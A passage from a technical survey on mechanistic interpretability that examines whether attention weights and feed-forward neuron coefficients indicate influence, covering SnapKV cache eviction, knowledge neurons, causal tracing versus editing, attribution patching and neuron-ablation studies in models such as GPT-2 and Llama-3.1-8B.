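If attention measured how much a token matters, keeping more of the attention should preserve more of the model's performance. Kang and Yoo tested this with SnapKV, using a cache of 128 tokens per head. SnapKV normally smooths its scores over neighbouring tokens. Removing the smoothing reduced the share of later queries' attention that the retained tokens missed by 11.5%, but also lowered the LongBench score by 1.7 points. The average run of adjacent retained tokens shrank from 10.4 to 1.8, which probably left too little of each passage intact. Four ways of compensating for the lost attention improved on their own measures by 8% to 57%, but changed the LongBench score by −0.5 to 0.02 points.

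Waiting until the model had written the start of its answer before deleting anything from the cache did help. With a delay of one decoding step and SnapKV's usual scores, Llama-3.1-8B reached 46.3, about the same as with the full cache. Some LongBench answers are so short that the model has nearly finished by then. Kang and Yoo report the same recovery for long summaries. This is surprising and needs replication, since two tokens can hardly determine a whole summary.

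Hwang and colleagues sampled many sets of tokens to delete, grouped the sets by the score each method gave them, and measured how much deleting them changed the model's later predictions. A higher score should mean a larger change. This relationship was clearest for their own score, which estimates the change in output, and weaker for the other scores, including SnapKV's.

Attention works as well as it does partly because the weights limit how much deleting tokens can change a head's output. If the deleted tokens had a total weight of $\beta$ and no value vector is longer than $V$, the output can move by at most $2\beta V$. Deleting tokens that held 5% of the attention therefore moves it by at most a tenth of $V$. *ForesightKV* (2026) uses a bound of this kind to justify keeping the tokens with the most attention.

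A small attention weight limits how much a token can affect one head's output for one query, but a large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect, because the token's vector may be close to what the head would output anyway. A token with small weights across many heads or many later queries can still have a large total effect, which is why *ForesightKV* adds up the attention a token will receive in the future. An analyst still has to cut a particular link to find out whether the model depends on it.

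## What a feed-forward coefficient leaves out

Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. A feed-forward coefficient is even harder to interpret on its own than an attention weight because it has no fixed scale. A value of 5 may be large for one neuron and ordinary for another.

### Neurons as keys and values

Geva and colleagues proposed a key-value reading of feed-forward layers in 2020, which gives one reason to treat a large coefficient as meaningful. On this reading, a neuron's input vector is a key that represents a pattern in the text so far, and the coefficient measures how strongly the text matches it. The output vector is a value that pushes the prediction towards tokens that tend to follow the pattern. If all of this were true, a large coefficient would mean that the model had detected a pattern and was using it to predict the next token.

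"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" tested the keys of ten random neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. Each neuron's coefficient was computed for every prefix of every sentence in the training data. Graduate students then read the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients for each neuron and noted any pattern that occurred in at least three of them. They found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons and 3.6 on average, and these patterns covered 65% to 80% of the prefixes. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers they more often concerned meaning, such as being about television shows.

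The evidence about values, the neurons' output vectors, is weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each output vector by the unembedding to find the token it favoured most, then checked whether that token came next in the text that gave the neuron its highest coefficient. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. Agreement rose from layer 11, but only to 3.5%. This is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, so the link between keys and values is real. The vectors in lower layers may encode information in a form that the unembedding can't decode.

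Agreement was better for output vectors that strongly favoured one token. Of the 100 vectors that favoured a single token most strongly, 97 were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, at least one of the corresponding neuron's top 50 texts continued with the favoured token.

The annotators saw only the texts with the highest coefficients, so the patterns they found may not explain a moderate coefficient on an ordinary text. A layer's output is also usually a mixture that can't be predicted from any single neuron. Geva and colleagues compared the highest-scoring token for a whole layer with the highest-scoring token for each of its neurons, using 4,000 sentence beginnings from outside the training data. In every layer, the layer's token matched none of its neurons' tokens in at least 68% of cases. When there was a match, the token was often a common word such as "the", or the text was very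 short.

### Coefficient times norm

There is a simple reason not to compare neurons by their coefficients alone. Suppose that a layer uses ReLU, and we multiply a neuron's input vector (and its bias, if it has one) by a positive number $c$ and divide its output vector by $c$. The coefficient becomes $c$ times as large, but the neuron adds the same vector as before:

$$(c\, m_k)\left(\frac{1}{c}\, u_k\right) = m_k u_k .$$

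A neuron's strength can be divided differently between its input and output vectors without changing the model's predictions, so a ranking by coefficient depends on how training happened to divide it. Multiplying the coefficient by the norm (length) of the output vector removes this dependence. Norm-based analysis of attention applies the same correction to value vectors.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) scores neurons by this product, $|m_k|\,\lVert u_k \rVert$. It uses the absolute value because GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, allows negative coefficients, and some neurons with negative coefficients ranked among a layer's top ten. Those ten neurons, out of 4,096, typically held about 5% of the layer's total score, and in some layers more than 10%. This is a large share for so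 few neurons, but the others still held most of the total.

They then estimated these ten neurons' direct effect on the logits of particular tokens, ignoring normalisation. They collected cases in which a feed-forward layer moved the model's eventual prediction into first place, where it stayed. In GPT-2, the largest change that any of the ten neurons made to this token's logit averaged 8.5, compared with 0.2 for ten random neurons. They concluded that higher coefficients mean greater influence on the output distribution.

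This conclusion goes further than the evidence. They selected the neurons by coefficient times norm, so the result can't support the coefficient alone. The comparison is also partly circular, because the size of the change in the logit is

$$|m_k|\,\lVert u_k \rVert\,\lVert U_w \rVert\,|\cos(u_k, U_w)| ,$$

and the first two factors are the selection score. Neurons with high scores will have large effects by this measure unless their vectors point in unhelpful directions. The measure is also a projection at an intermediate layer and does not include what later layers do with the result.

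### Direction and sign

Suppose three neurons at the last position of a text affect the logit of a candidate next word. We project their output vectors onto the direction that raises this logit, as in the three-token attention example, and hold the final rescaling fixed.

| Neuron | Coefficient | Norm of $u_k$ | Coefficient size × norm | Projection of $u_k$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
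| A | 5.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| C | −0.15 | 5 | 0.75 | −4 | 0.6 |

Neuron A has by far the largest coefficient but contributes least. Multiplying by the norm correctly puts B at the top, but it still ranks A above C. C contributes more than A because its vector lies closer to the line of the output direction, with a cosine of −0.8 compared with 0.5 for A. C's output vector points away from the candidate word, but its coefficient is also negative, so C raises the word's logit. An analyst who looked only at the output vector would conclude that C lowers the logit, and one who listed only positive coefficients would miss C.

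The projection also depends on which word we ask about. Neuron A has a coefficient of 5.0 whether the candidate is "Paris" or "London", so the coefficient can't explain why the model preferred one to the other. To explain that preference, we need to project $u_k$ onto the difference between the two words' unembedding columns.

An intervention in the 2022 study shows how much the choice of output vectors matters. Geva and colleagues searched GPT-2 for neurons whose output vectors favoured words such as "safe" and "thank", picked ten by hand, and set their coefficients to 3. On prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, although the model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. When they instead picked ten neurons with an automatic toxicity rating and set those coefficients to 3, the share fell only to 52.7%. The experiment also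 shows that changing coefficients can affect behaviour, but not that their natural values measure influence.

A large contribution to a logit may still leave the model's answer unchanged. Geva and colleagues traced the most extreme scores in GPT-2 to groups containing 1.7% of its neurons. Some of these, in the upper layers, promoted rare tokens without changing the most likely ones. The extreme scores occurred mainly when the text had three tokens or fewer or when the next token was obvious, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence.

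### Gated layers

Many recent models, including Llama, Gemma and OLMo, use gated feed-forward layers. A neuron in such a layer has two input vectors, and the coefficient is a product of two readings of the residual stream:

$$m_k = \mathrm{Swish}(g_k \cdot x)\,(w_k \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}} .$$

Here $g_k$ is the gate vector and $w_k$ is the other input vector. Swish is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and slightly below zero when $z$ is moderately negative. Gemma uses a similar function instead.

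*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes how a second reading, alongside the gate reading, changes what a neuron can do. If the gate reading is 4 and the second reading is 2, the coefficient is about 7.9. If the second reading is −2 instead, the coefficient is about −7.9, and the neuron subtracts the vector it would otherwise have added. A gate reading of −1 usually counts as closed, but with a second reading of 10 it still gives a coefficient of about −2.7.

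The coefficient therefore no longer shows how well a text matches a single key. A value of about 3.9 can come from gate and input readings of 4 and 1, or of 1 and 5.4. Its sign is arbitrary. If we reverse both $w_k$ and $u_k$, the coefficient changes sign but the neuron adds the same vector. The sign therefore doesn't show whether the text contains evidence for or against something. The argument about scale also applies exactly to gated layers, because the coefficient is proportional to $w_k$.

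Gerstner and Schütze compared the input and output vectors of neurons in 12 models. In early and middle layers, the cosine between $w_k$ and $u_k$ was typically positive, so when the gate is open, these neurons tend to strengthen what is already in the residual stream. In the last layers it was typically negative, so neurons tend to weaken what is there. A neuron that responds strongly to signs that the next word is "review" may therefore make that word more or less likely depending on its layer, and an accurate description of what triggers the neuron can still suggest the wrong effect.

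### Neurons that are always active

Often we want to know why this text led to this answer, and then it makes sense to compare each coefficient with its average, as mean ablation does. Suppose that A's coefficient is 4.9 on average, B's is 0.1 and C's is 0. Relative to these averages, the contributions are

$$(5.0 - 4.9) \times 0.1 = 0.01, \qquad (0.8 - 0.1) \times 1.5 = 1.05, \qquad (-0.15 - 0) \times (-4) = 0.6 .$$

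Neuron A already ranked last, but now its contribution nearly disappears. Removing A would still lower the logit by 0.5, but it would have about the same effect on almost any other text, so the coefficient of 5.0 doesn't show what was special about this one.

### Cancellation between neurons

If we add a neuron D with a coefficient of 3 and a projection of −0.4, it contributes −1.2 to the logit and exactly cancels B. Removing B lowers the logit by 1.2, removing D raises it by 1.2, and removing both changes nothing. A list of important neurons based on individual direct effects could correctly include both B and D, although together they add nothing to the logit. The cancellation isn't visible from the coefficients, because both are positive.

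Opposing neurons also occur in trained models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that neurons with similar inputs often push the output in opposite directions. They therefore designed *ADAG*, their method for grouping neurons and describing the groups automatically, to keep such neurons in separate groups. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting one group of neurons to zero lowered this to 52.7%, while removing a group that worked against southern capitals raised it to 98.4%. The coefficients alone would not have distinguished a group that supports the answer from one that opposes it.

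A token can also lose its top rank without any neuron lowering its logit. In the 2022 study, the ten highest-scoring neurons changed the logit of such a token by only 0.1 on average in GPT-2. Geva and colleagues take this as a sign that feed-forward layers work mainly by promoting other tokens. Explaining why a token lost its top rank may therefore require including neurons that have no direct effect on that token.

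### Why contributions are approximate

The contributions in the table assume that the final rescaling stays the same when a neuron is removed. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error this assumption causes for attention heads in GPT-2 Small. They compared each head's direct effect on the logit of the correct token when the scale was held fixed and when it was recomputed after removing the head's output. The fixed-scale estimates were off by 49% of the average size of the effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%. They also fine-tuned a version of the model to work without the rescaling, and the error disappeared.

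The error is probably smaller for a typical neuron, because its output makes up less of the residual stream than a whole head's. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) replaced the coefficients of 100 random neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small with their averages. This affected the model's loss about equally whether or not the scale could change.

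For six other neurons in that layer, the scale accounted for a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. These "entropy neurons" have long output vectors that lie almost entirely in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. They hardly change any logit directly, but they make the residual stream longer, so the rescaling shrinks all the logits. Suppose the rest of the stream has length 3 and puts one candidate 3 logits ahead of its only rival. A neuron that adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to the stream raises the length to 5, which reduces the lead to $3 \times 3/5 = 1.8$. The leading candidate's probability falls from 95% to 86%, although the fixed-scale formula gives the neuron a contribution of zero to both logits.

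The projection misses an effect of entropy neurons that coefficient times norm might suggest. Stolfo and colleagues found these neurons in several models, including Llama 2 7B. Replacing each neuron's coefficient with its average changed the model's confidence but seldom its top prediction. Whether such a neuron counts as influential therefore depends on whether we want to explain the model's answer or its confidence in that answer.

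Contributions that add up in logits do not add up in probabilities, and equal logit contributions can change a probability by very different amounts. With two candidates, adding 1 to a candidate's logit raises its probability from 50% to 73%, but from 99% to only 99.6%. *IG-Lens* (2026) proposes a form of integrated gradients that divides the change in probability exactly among a model's layers.

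### Effects on distant positions

A neuron can also affect the answer indirectly, through later layers and from earlier positions. For example, a neuron at the word "Dallas" might add information about Texas, which a later attention head moves to the position where the model answers "Austin". An analyst who lists only the coefficients at the final position will miss that neuron.

Arora and colleagues used 100 web documents, cut to 128 tokens each, to estimate how much every neuron at every position in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributed to the logit of each correct next token. For each prediction, they found the neuron with the largest estimated contribution in each layer. In the first layer, this neuron was at an earlier position than the prediction more than half the time. In later layers it was more often at the same position, as expected, because fewer attention heads remain to carry its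 output to other positions.

The coefficients also depended on distant text. Arora and colleagues took 128 random neurons from each layer and traced their highest coefficients back to the input tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained the coefficients well only in the first three layers. The words just before a neuron's strongest response may therefore be only part of what caused it, especially in later layers.

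These results come from multiplying each coefficient by a modified gradient, not from removing neurons one at a time. The method keeps attention weights fixed, so it omits any effect a neuron has by changing where later heads attend. Arora and colleagues also left out the first token, which received most of the input attribution in later layers, probably because it is an attention sink. The findings are good evidence that distant effects are common among the strongest neurons, but they don't establish the size of any one neuron's total effect.

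### Interpretable neurons and influential neurons

A neuron is interpretable if we can describe which texts give it a high coefficient. The 2020 annotations support the claim that neurons are interpretable, but they don't show whether a larger coefficient means more influence, because they concern how the text affects the coefficient, not how the coefficient affects the output.

The same distinction applies to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025), which compares neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders on a benchmark designed for autoencoders. The table gives results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and of Llama-3.1-8B. "Description" measures how well another language model can summarise what activates a feature and then predict when it will be active. "Probing" measures how well a few features reveal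 properties of a text, such as its sentiment. "Causal edit" measures how often changing features changes one chosen fact about an entity, such as the capital of Japan. The random model has the same architecture but untrained weights.

| Model | Units | Description | Probing | Causal edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Autoencoder features | 0.782 | 0.846 | 0.002 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Neurons | 0.710 | 0.827 | 0.012 |
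| Gemma-2-2B | Neurons, random model | 0.679 | 0.798 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Autoencoder features | 0.817 | 0.879 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Neurons | 0.751 | 0.876 | 0.007 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Neurons, random model | 0.656 | 0.837 | – |

Neurons did nearly as well as autoencoder features at probing and somewhat worse on description. This is a fair reason to study neurons directly before training an autoencoder. But neurons in a random model, which has learned nothing, scored almost as well on description as trained neurons in Gemma. A good description score is therefore weak evidence that a neuron does anything useful. Edits almost never succeeded with either kind of unit, though this may be partly due to limitations of the editing method.

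Multiplying the coefficients by the norms of the output vectors hardly changed the description scores, as expected, because it scales all of a neuron's coefficients by the same number and leaves its top texts the same. The norm matters when we compare different neurons, as Ye and colleagues did when they kept only the ten neurons with the largest coefficients for each token and set the rest to zero. The description score in Gemma rose to 0.772, but the ten neurons accounted for only 16% of the variance in the layer's output, and 24% in Llama. Large coefficients were easier to describe, but most of what the layer added came from other neurons. Selecting the ten by coefficient times norm explained the same share of the variance in each model as selecting them by coefficient alone, so the norm made little difference in these layers.

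One of the paper's authors also inspected 50 neurons and 50 autoencoder features from Gemma without knowing which were which, and found no clear pattern in 36 of the neurons and 35 of the features. In 2020, annotators had found a pattern in every neuron, but a pattern had to appear in only three of 25 texts to count. The share of neurons that count as interpretable evidently depends a good deal on the criterion, and perhaps on the model. In gated layers, it may also depend on the coefficient's sign, because Ye and colleagues associated a neuron only with texts that gave it a positive coefficient. A neuron may have just as much effect on texts where its coefficient is strongly negative.

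Ye and colleagues also compared Gemma's neurons with a transcoder, a sparse network trained to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Only 5.7% of the neurons closely matched a transcoder feature, and 41% had no similar feature. Two largely different sets of units can therefore be about equally easy to describe, so the quality of the descriptions doesn't show which set better explains how the model reached an answer.

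## Neuron rankings compared with the effects of removing neurons

Researchers test whether highly ranked neurons influence an answer by removing them and measuring the change in the output. In some of the first such experiments on language models, researchers looked for neurons that store facts.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, gave BERT sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They scored each feed-forward neuron at the position of the blank by integrated gradients over its coefficient:

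$$\mathrm{Attr}(k) = m_k \int_0^1 P'(\alpha\, m_k)\, d\alpha .$$

Here $P(c)$ is the probability of the correct answer when neuron $k$ has the coefficient $c$, and $P'$ is its derivative. The formula varies one neuron at a time, so the integral equals $P(m_k) - P(0)$, the fall in probability when that neuron alone is set to zero. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps.

A neuron may score highly on one sentence because of that sentence's wording or grammar. To filter out such neurons, the study used about nine differently worded prompts per fact on average. It kept a neuron only if the neuron's score reached a fifth of the highest score on most of these prompts, and it adjusted the required share of prompts until about two to five of BERT's 36,864 feed-forward neurons remained for each fact. For comparison, the study ran the same selection with the coefficient itself as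 the score.

| | Selected by attribution | Selected by coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Change in the answer's probability when set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the answer's probability when doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |
| Neurons shared by two facts of the same kind | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts of different kinds | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Average coefficient on texts that mention subject and answer | 0.485 | 2.472 |
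| Average coefficient on random texts | −0.018 | 2.244 |

The ranking by coefficient mostly selected neurons that are active on almost any text. Nearly half of the neurons it selected for one fact it also selected for an unrelated fact, and their coefficients were about as large on random texts. They resemble neuron A in the earlier example, whose coefficient of 5.0 was hardly above its average.

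The attribution score did better partly because it measures the effect of zeroing a neuron, and the test zeroes neurons. The more informative result is that zeroing the neurons with consistently large coefficients hardly affected the answer. But coefficients did carry information when Dai and colleagues compared the same neuron across texts. The neurons selected by attribution had an average coefficient of 0.485 on texts that mentioned both the subject and the answer, and close to zero on the others.

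### What knowledge neurons store

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for the plural words "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that". Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely before a noun and most singular ones more likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that can come before a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but occurs more often with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons store "token expression patterns", which reflect how often words occur together, rather than knowledge.

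They also object that the effects are small. Editing the selected neurons reversed the model's choice between a correct and an incorrect form in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, they cite tests by Yunzhi Yao and colleagues in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

The first objection is to the word "knowledge" and does little to undermine the use of these neurons as attributions, because a neuron that responds to common word combinations can still have contributed to an answer. The second objection matters more because it shows that a top-ranked neuron can be unable to change the answer. The ranking may still be correct, since perhaps no group of two to five neurons decides the answer.

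*Knowledge Localization* (2024) reports that the neurons associated with some facts vary with the query, and argues that any account of how the model selects those neurons should include attention. Keeping only neurons shared by many prompts, as Dai and colleagues did, would discard neurons that matter for one wording. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) cites a finding that separate subsets of knowledge neurons can each express the same fact. If so, removing one subset could have little effect even though the model had used it.

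### Why successful edits are weak evidence

To support a claim about where a model stores a fact, researchers often change the model there and check that its answer changes. Dai and colleagues did this by altering the output vectors of about four neurons per fact to favour a new answer. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they made the same change to random neurons.

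*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the place where a fact seems to be stored is also the best place to change it. They studied whole feed-forward layers, not neurons, using 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing. This method adds noise to the sentence's subject so that the model no longer gives the answer, then restores the original outputs of a few neighbouring layers at one position and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. They changed each fact with ROME, which edits the output matrix of a single feed-forward layer.

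Tracing effects were poor predictors of edit success, although edits should work best in layers with large tracing effects if facts are easiest to change where they are stored. In layer 6, the default for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

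Hase and colleagues found that ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer they tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. This can't be the only reason tracing explained so little, because they also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in success on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained.

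They conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions, and that an edit can override information that the model stored in another layer. The algebra of a single neuron shows how. If we add a vector $\Delta$ to a neuron's output vector, the direct effect on the logit of the new answer is $m_k\,(\Delta \cdot U_w)$. This depends on the neuron's coefficient but not on its old output vector, so the edit can succeed even if the neuron had contributed nothing to the old answer. Editing the output vector of a neuron with a large coefficient on a text will therefore have a large direct effect on that text. Random neurons are also a weak control for Dai and colleagues' edits, because many of them may have small coefficients.

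Hase and colleagues suggest that understanding a model's mechanisms better may not always help people change its behaviour. Niu and colleagues agree with their reassessment of causal tracing but reject this suggestion. They blame the focus on feed-forward layers and expect an account that includes attention to be more useful.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) replies that some methods of locating facts are more useful than others. Its experiments compared editing the components with large direct effects on the logits with editing the places where the model first retrieves a fact. After edits to the components with large direct effects, the model could still produce the fact in another format, and further training could restore the original behaviour. Edits to the places of retrieval were more robust. These results are a good reason not to give up on localisation, but they are also evidence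 against using direct effects alone to decide what to edit.

### Coefficient times gradient

Zeroing neurons one at a time is the simplest way to measure their total effects, but it takes one run of the model per neuron. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a 70-billion-parameter model has 2.7 billion neurons to test on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron once per token position.

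A gradient can estimate all these effects at once. Let $f(m_k)$ be the output as a function of one neuron's coefficient, with later layers recomputed. The first-order Taylor expansion around the actual coefficient gives $f(0) \approx f(m_k) - m_k\, \partial f/\partial m_k$, so the effect of the neuron is

$$f(m_k) - f(0) \;\approx\; m_k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial m_k} \;=\; m_k\,(u_k \cdot g) .$$

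Here $g$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the residual stream at the neuron's position, just after its layer. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues use this approximation to justify their neuron scores in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025).

The formula has the same form as the neuron's direct effect on a logit, with $g$ in place of $U_w$. As with attention times gradient, $g$ includes the response of later layers, so a neuron at an earlier position can also get a large score.

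Attribution patching compares a text with another version of it by replacing $m_k$ in the product with $m_k - \tilde m_k$, where $\tilde m_k$ is the coefficient on the other version. It is a fast approximation to resample ablation, requiring two forward passes and one backward pass for all neurons together.

### When the estimate fails

Coefficient times gradient gives the exact effect of removing a neuron only if the output changes in proportion to the coefficient. Suppose that a candidate word is 4 logits ahead of its only rival, and that one neuron adds 6 logits to this lead. The word has a probability of 98% with the neuron and 12% without it, when it would be 2 logits behind, so the neuron's true effect is 0.86. But at 98%, small changes in the lead barely affect the probability, so the estimate is only 0.11. If we use the difference between the two logits as the output, the estimate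 is 6, which is exact in this example.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the error with the next term of the expansion:

$$f(m_k) - f(0) \;\approx\; m_k f'(m_k) - \tfrac12\, m_k^2 f''(m_k) .$$

Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second term by the size of the first to get a reliability score. A ratio well below 1 suggests the first-order estimate is safe, while a ratio near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In the example the ratio is 2.9, so the score would correctly identify the estimate as unreliable. Adding the second term raises the estimate to 0.41, still less than half the true effect. For such large changes, they divide the change into several steps and correct each one. With five steps, this reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B.

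They also found that the error came mainly from the response of later layers, not from the neuron's own activation function. The curvature $f''$ through the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). An analyst therefore can't tell from a neuron's activation function whether the estimate of its effect is reliable. The correction takes one forward and two backward passes per component. By this count, it takes more computation than ablating the component, which needs one forward pass and gives the exact effect.

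Kramár and colleagues describe another failure, in which a neuron's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. A gradient that overstates the indirect effect by 10% then gives an estimate of $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$, a tenth of the true value. Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the estimate with the gradient through one layer blocked each time, then averages the absolute values. Of the three neurons whose rank GradDrop improved most, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, which fits this explanation. The third had no direct effect, so its error must have had another cause.

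They recommend using the gradient to list candidate neurons and then ablating these one by one, which removes false positives with little computation. They also ablate random subsets of the neurons left off the list to look for any that the gradient missed.

### Small sets of neurons that control a task

Most recent studies test a ranking by ablating many neurons at once. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how few neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the next word should be "have", not "has". They ranked neurons using 300 pairs of sentences, each pair with one singular and one plural subject. Then they kept only the highest-ranked neurons, set the rest to their average values, and tested the model on 40 new pairs.

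For a set $C$ of neurons, let $\ell(C)$ be the average difference between the logits of the correct and the incorrect verb when only these neurons work normally. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\ell(C) - \ell(\varnothing)}{\ell(M) - \ell(\varnothing)} , \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\ell(M \setminus C) - \ell(\varnothing)}{\ell(M) - \ell(\varnothing)} ,$$

where $M$ is the set of all neurons and $\varnothing$ is the empty set. Faithfulness should be close to 1, meaning that the set is enough to restore the behaviour. Completeness should be close to 0, meaning that the behaviour disappears without the set.

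Integrated gradients gave fairly small sets of neurons, but RelP, a different rule for computing the gradient, worked better. RelP leaves the forward pass unchanged. In the backward pass, it treats the attention weights, the rescaling factor and the nonlinear part of the activation function as constants, and it halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the input. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten.

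A gradient with deliberate errors can predict ablations better than a method that uses true gradients because a true gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and an ablation is a large change. Similarly, in the relevance propagation experiments on BERT, holding the attention weights constant gave closer agreement with leave-one-out.

The metric compares two forms of the same verb, so the 200 neurons explain why the model prefers "have" to "has", but not how it predicts that a verb should come next. The circuit included only neurons, so the attention heads presumably kept working and moved information about the subject to the verb. Still, passing both tests is strong evidence that these neurons as a group control the choice of verb form.

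Intervening on neurons chosen by gradient also has specific effects in larger models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used attribution patching to find the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks, covering language and formal, physical and social reasoning, in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They replaced these neurons' activations with their values on an altered version of the input, then tested the model on a different task. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average for tasks from the same domain and by 2.5% for tasks from other domains. General damage to the model would have hurt both kinds of task. Yamamoto and colleagues found a similar contrast when they masked less than 1% of neurons in six models. Scores on tests of cultural knowledge fell by up to 30%, while scores on general language tests stayed about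 the same.

### Attribution and activation in five models

None of these three studies shows whether a ranking by activation would have done as well. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, using five models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They worked with single rows of weight matrices in both attention and feed-forward layers, which are not the same as neurons in the sense used here. They ranked all of a model's rows together, then set a portion of them to zero, from either the bottom or the top of the ranking. If the ranking is good, zeroing the lowest rows should do the model little harm and zeroing the highest rows should do a lot.

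The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B with 30% of rows removed. Perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting text, measures the harm. Stability is the rank correlation between scores computed from 8 text samples and scores computed from 128.

| Ranking | Stability | Perplexity without the lowest 30% | Perplexity without the highest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
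| Weights times activations (Wanda) | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1,400,000 |
| Average of the two attribution rankings | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1,540,000 |

Removing the rows that activation ranked lowest badly hurt the model's performance. The attribution rankings were far better at identifying rows the model could do without, but removing 30% of rows still hurt it substantially. With the averaged ranking, its mean accuracy on eight standard tasks was 0.392, compared with about 0.28 for guessing. The two activation-based rankings were also the most consistent across different texts, so consistency is no evidence that a ranking is right.

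A control suggests that much of the difference comes from how many rows each layer loses. Eswar and colleagues removed rows at random but took the same number from each layer as the attribution method had. Perplexity was 1,301 with the layer counts from integrated gradients and 459 with those from relevance propagation. Both are far below 139,874, and the second is also below the 830 that relevance propagation reached with its own choice of rows. For integrated gradients, the choice of rows within layers clearly helped as well. Activations have no common scale across layers, so ranking them across the whole model may be an especially unfavourable test. They might do better within one layer.

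In a separate test of behaviour, zeroing rows chosen by attribution made models refuse certain requests, but zeroing random rows from the same layers did not. Two attribution methods produced this effect with largely different rows.

### Learning the ranking

The methods so far compute a score for each neuron and only afterwards test the set. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train the scores on the test itself. Their method gives each component a score $s_k$ that starts at zero. At each training step it draws a random set size $K$ and converts the scores into mask values between 0 and 1,

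$$\alpha_k = \sigma(s_k + c) ,$$

with $c$ chosen so that the values add up to $K$. Each component then outputs a mixture of its normal value, with weight $\alpha_k$, and its value on another input, with weight $1 - \alpha_k$. Gradient descent adjusts the scores so that the model still gives the original answer. Because $K$ varies, one ranking has to work for small and large sets alike, and each smaller set lies inside the larger ones.

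This training is closely related to the gradient methods. The gradient at the first step equals the coefficient-times-gradient score, with the other input as the baseline and the mask applied. One step of plain gradient descent gives, on average, a weighted form of integrated gradients. Further steps adjust each component's score according to which other components the mask keeps, which a single gradient on the unmodified model can't account for.

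The method's entry on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark leaderboard ranked connections between components and scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The researchers also tested rankings of individual feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and report strong results.

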